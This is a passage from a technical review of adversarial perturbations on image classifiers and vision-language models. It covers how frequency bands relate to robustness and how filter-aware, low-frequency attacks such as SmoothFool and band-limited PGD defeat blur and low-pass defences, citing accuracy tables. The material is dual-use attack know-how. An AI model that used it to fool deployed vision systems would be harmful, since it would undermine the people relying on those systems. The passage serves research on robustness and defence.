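| 28 to 56 | 4 to 8 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 | −0.81 |

The strongest correlation was with a middle band that earlier research had found important for human object recognition. To test whether reliance on a band causes robustness, the researchers trained new networks after scrambling the positions of waves outside that band in 30% or 50% of the training images. They left the strength of every wave unchanged. Attacks on the new networks confirmed that reliance had shifted as intended.

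Relying more on the middle band made the networks less robust than ordinary ones, despite the correlation of 0.98, and so did combining it with low frequencies. Relying more on low frequencies alone helped slightly at best, even though it changed the networks' frequency profiles much more than matching brain activity had. The study concludes that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and contributes little to robustness. The networks were small and the bias came only from the training images, so a different architecture might give a different result.

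Yin and colleagues also found that frequency alone didn't predict robustness to fog. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same spectrum as the changes that fog makes to an image. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two distortions with the same spectrum can affect a classifier very differently because their waves can line up in different ways.

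Training a network to use low frequencies could make blurring a less effective defense. In the 2026 experiments, the perturbations moved into the frequency bands that the networks were trained to use. A blur removes little from a perturbation whose waves are more than 64 pixels long.

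## Attacks that allow for the filter

In nearly all the recoveries described so far, the attacker computed the perturbation on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the blur can put the perturbation into frequencies that the blur keeps, regardless of which frequencies the designer trained the network to use.

### The blur as an extra layer

A blur G in front of a classifier g acts as a fixed first layer, so the two together form a new classifier, g(G(x)). By the chain rule, its loss gradient is

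∇ₓ L(g(G(x))) = Gᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the original classifier's loss at the blurred image. For a symmetric kernel, Gᵀ is the same blur, apart from effects at the image borders. The filter-aware gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient at the blurred photograph, blurred once more. A fine checkerboard almost disappears from it, while slower patterns remain.

In the linear model with independent weights, seven passes of the 5×5 Gaussian leave about 5% of the unfiltered shift in the score if the attacker ignores the filter. An attacker who allows for it gets 16% of that unfiltered shift with a perturbation of the same size, because the whole perturbation goes into patterns that pass through. The blur then undoes attacks up to about 6 times the minimum size, instead of 20 times. After a single pass, the remaining shifts are 36% and 43%, so allowing for a light blur helps the attacker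 very little.

In this model, an attack needs a larger perturbation to get through the blur, but the unfiltered network can be fooled by a very small one. If 1/255 is enough without the filter, as it was for the agama, then about 6/255 is enough behind seven passes, which is well within a limit of 16/255. The blur also lowers the photograph's own score, which further reduces the perturbation needed.

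Filter-aware perturbations should also have larger patch means. In the linear model, the best filter-aware perturbation under an L2 budget is a blurred copy of the weights, so neighbouring values mostly share a sign. The average of a 5×5 patch is typically 0.77 times the size of a pixel change, compared with 0.20 times for independent values. Seven passes of the filter leave 71% of this perturbation's standard deviation, compared with 16% for independent signs. The larger patch means are a prediction, since Cha and colleagues don't report patch means for filter-aware perturbations.

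A network trained behind a blur can learn larger weights for the frequencies that the blur weakens, so training may remove even the modest protection that the linear model predicts. That could be one reason Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, who used an attacker that knew about the filter, found that a blur at the input made almost no difference on Tiny ImageNet.

### Accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence

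Carlini and Wagner made the argument about the extra layer in 2017, when they examined the 3×3 mean filter that Li and Li had proposed. They attacked the filter and the classifier as one network on small images and found that the perturbations did not have to be any larger. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues extended the approach to defences with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence on the image but approximates its derivative. Sharma and colleagues cite both works as evidence that attackers can easily get round many proposed defences.

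Cha and colleagues used this approximation to test their own filters on 5,000 images, a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. The classifier was ResNet-152, and the attack was ten steps of L∞ PGD at 16/255. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of about 13/255 to the input each time the defence ran. The table gives accuracy in per cent. NRP is an earlier network for purifying images.

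| Defence, with random noise | No attack | Filter-unaware attack | Filter-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Gaussian smoothing | 63.06 | 44.46 | 7.90 |
| Gaussian plus restoration network, four passes | 66.58 | 45.64 | 24.56 |
| Gaussian plus restoration network, five passes | 61.20 | 48.42 | 33.20 |
| NRP | 66.56 | 37.30 | 33.52 |

The drop in accuracy from 44.46% to 7.90% removes almost all the benefit of the blur. The same ten-step attack left an undefended ResNet-152 with 6.20% accuracy, so the blur adds only 1.7 percentage points against this attacker.

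All the filter-aware figures are upper bounds, because they count the photographs on which this attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. The attack's ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly the 16/255 budget, so a pixel value that starts at its original brightness cannot reach the limit if it reverses direction even once. More steps can make a large difference, as they did in tests by Guesmi and colleagues on VGG-19.

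The random noise also hinders the attacker, because each step follows the gradient for one random draw, and the gradient changes with the next draw. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that averaging over ten draws lowered the accuracy of RobustNet, a network with noise in its layers, by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD. Cha and colleagues don't mention such averaging. The approximate derivative may have weakened the attack further, especially for the restoration network, where errors can build up from one pass to the next.

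These obstacles make it hard to judge how much of the 33.20% comes from real robustness. Going from four passes to five raised filter-aware accuracy by almost nine points but lowered clean accuracy by five. A longer chain of passes could produce this pattern just by making the gradient harder to follow. The noise clearly mattered for NRP, which had only 9.60% accuracy against the filter-unaware attack in the main experiments, run without noise.

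A filter that cuts off high frequencies completely does no better than a blur. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested frequency compression on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy was as high as 50% at an L2 distance of 0.4 (a typical change of about 1.8/255 per value) when the attacker ignored the filter, but fell to 0% when the attacker used the filter's gradient. They also tested a network with low-pass filtering built into every convolutional layer, and it did not resist gradient attacks either.

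Pei and colleagues report 59.77% accuracy for their diffusion purifier on ImageNet, measured against an attacker who knows the defence. But the purifier is random and takes many steps, which makes its gradient hard to follow, so this figure should count as an upper bound too. The main results that Nie and colleagues report for CLIP come from attacks on the model without its correction step, so they don't measure how well the correction would work against an attacker who planned for it.

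### Attackers who only suspect a filter

Cha and colleagues defend the filter-unaware setting by arguing that a company can keep its filter secret. But secrecy helps only if the attacker needs to know which filter is used. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested whether attackers need this knowledge, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They computed attacks that allowed for one kind of distortion, then measured accuracy when the defender used another. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for two of the defences.

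| Distortion the attacker allowed for | Defender uses frequency compression | Defender uses Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.32 | 92.53 |
| Frequency compression | 0.20 | 81.15 |
| Colour-depth reduction | 3.85 | 47.30 |
| Low-rank compression | 1.99 | 46.52 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.45 | 51.50 |
| Uniform noise | 3.45 | 30.15 |
| Laplace noise | 3.05 | 23.80 |

The low-pass filter failed against every one of these attacks, including those that allowed only for noise or rounding. An attack has to move the image further past the decision boundary to survive any of these distortions, and the extra distance was evidently enough to survive the filter too. The filter was mild, lowering clean accuracy by only 0.24 points. A stronger one might have resisted the attacks better but lowered clean accuracy more. Dziedzic and Krishnan report similar trends on ImageNet.

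The attack that accounted for frequency compression had to use frequencies that the filter keeps, yet Gaussian noise still brought accuracy back to 81.15%. A small perturbation can therefore be fragile even when a low-pass filter doesn't remove it, which supports the fragility explanation for attacks that stop close to the boundary.

### Smooth perturbations for ImageNet networks

A band-limited attack restricts the perturbation to chosen frequencies, whether or not there is a filter. Researchers can therefore use it to find out whether harmful low-frequency perturbations exist and how large they have to be.

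*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest smooth perturbation that changes a label. It modifies DeepFool by blurring the direction of each step with a Gaussian of chosen width. At a width of 2 pixels, which blurs slightly more than seven passes of the 5×5 kernel, the attack succeeded on over 99.9% of correctly labelled photographs for five ImageNet networks. The perturbations' L2 norms were about twice DeepFool's on four of the networks and only about 10% larger on Inception v3. For ResNet-101 the average norm was 0.55, a typical change of less than 0.4/255 per value.

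The linear model with independent weights predicts that blurring the attack direction at this width makes the perturbation about 3.5 times as long, because the blur removes most of the gradient's energy. The measured length only doubled, which suggests that the gradients of these networks have more energy at low frequencies than independent values would. This agrees with the correlations that Ilyas and colleagues found between neighbouring gradient values on ImageNet.

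Much smoother perturbations also work. The attack fooled the ImageNet networks on every correctly labelled photograph at a width of about 19 pixels, and on a fifth of them at 165 pixels, where the pattern is close to a uniform tint. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on half the images at a width of 33 pixels, which is wider than the images themselves. Dabouei and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbations, which grew as they became smoother.

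Smoothness also helped perturbations get past defences that the attacker knew nothing about. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool succeeded 11.2% of the time against a trained denoiser, while smooth perturbations succeeded 43.7% of the time at a width of 1 pixel and 66.2% at 5 pixels. Some of that gain probably comes from the smooth perturbations' larger size. Training a network on smooth perturbations protected it only partly. After training on perturbations of width 1, new ones of that width succeeded 11.5% of the time, but those of width 5 still succeeded 53.4% of the time.

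### Low-frequency attacks on defended networks

Sharma and colleagues compared attacks at a fixed budget of 16/255, using 1,000 images and the leading defences from a 2017 competition. The attacks used the momentum version of PGD with ten steps. For the restricted attacks, they took the discrete cosine transform of the whole 299×299 perturbation and kept only the 128×128 block of lowest frequencies, about 18% of the total. The table shows how often perturbations computed on one group of networks fooled a different network.

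| Networks used to compute the attack | Frequencies allowed | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | The same, with a trained denoiser | The same, with a median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | All | 70% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Three ordinary | Lowest 18% | 65% | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| Three adversarially trained | All | 19% | 13% | 5.8% | 18% |
| Three adversarially trained | Lowest 18% | 62% | 60% | 60% | 59% |

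Removing the high frequencies from the perturbations made the attacks far more successful against the defended networks. The median filter made almost no difference to the strongest attack, which succeeded 59% of the time with the filter and 60% without it. The filter was only tested in front of an adversarially trained network, so these results don't show how well it would protect an ordinary classifier.

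Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not generally help against undefended networks. It slightly lowered the success of perturbations computed on ordinary networks, and it weakened the attack when the attacker had full access to the target. With that access, low frequencies still worked better than the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen ones.

On CIFAR-10, every restriction weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained network at 8/255, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32×32 frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16×16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4×4. The network mislabelled 12.9% of images without an attack, so the 4×4 attack added a modest 13.6 percentage points, but it used only sixteen frequencies per colour channel.

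Maiya and colleagues made a finer comparison by restricting PGD to one of the 64 block frequencies at a time. High frequencies were the most effective against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, but adversarial training reversed the order. This reversal did not occur on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial training made the networks more robust across the spectrum. The L∞ version of this attack isn't strictly confined to its chosen frequency because of the sign step.

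### The cost of staying at low frequencies

Nie and colleagues found that an attack on CLIP restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. This is an eightfold difference, compared with a doubling in length for the mildest smooth perturbations on most of the ImageNet networks.

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of waves in each band. In a related test, Nie and colleagues set the low band at 0 to 30 cycles per image, which contains only 5.6% of the waves in a 224×224 picture. If CLIP's gradient were equally strong at every frequency, an attacker confined to that band would need a perturbation about four times as long as an attacker confined to the other frequencies would. Sharma and colleagues gave each band the same number of waves and found that low-frequency attacks worked best. The models also differ,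 so the number of waves probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

A study of newer models seems to contradict the CLIP result more directly. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They used PGD at 8/255 on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The attack succeeded over 79% of the time whether it could use all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones.

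The two findings are compatible if 8/255 is more than any of the three attacks needs to succeed. If the eightfold ratio for CLIP also holds at smaller budgets, a low-frequency attack at 8/255 would do as much damage as a high-frequency one at 1/255, and an unrestricted attack at 1/255 already reduces CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to zero. A comparison at such a large budget can't show whether some attacks need larger perturbations than others. Testing the vision-language models at 1/255 or 2/255 would be more informative.

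The task may also matter. A multiple-choice question offers only a few answers, and the models Wani and colleagues tested often change theirs without any attack. Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer on 37.6% of images in response to at least one mild alteration, such as a small shift, a rotation or added text. Wani and colleagues also found that random high-frequency noise changed answers about as often as low-frequency noise. Nie and colleagues measured damage to CLIP itself, while a vision-language model's answer also depends on the language model that reads the image features.

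Low-frequency perturbations can also be easier to see. With a budget of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues found that perturbations restricted to the lowest 128×128 frequencies or fewer were visible, although people could still recognise the pictures. Nie and colleagues describe conspicuous waves at the same budget. Maiya and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger datasets, but their standard ImageNet budget was only 4/255. Visibility may not deter every attacker, since Dabouei and colleagues suggest that a smooth pattern could pass for a natural shadow.

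An attacker facing an unfiltered network has little reason to accept a larger or more visible perturbation, so ordinary attacks use high frequencies as well as low ones, and a blur can remove much of what they produce. Once the attacker allows for the filter, it protects the network only because low-frequency perturbations must be larger or more visible to succeed. For most of the networks tested here, a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 16/255 was enough for these attacks to succeed.
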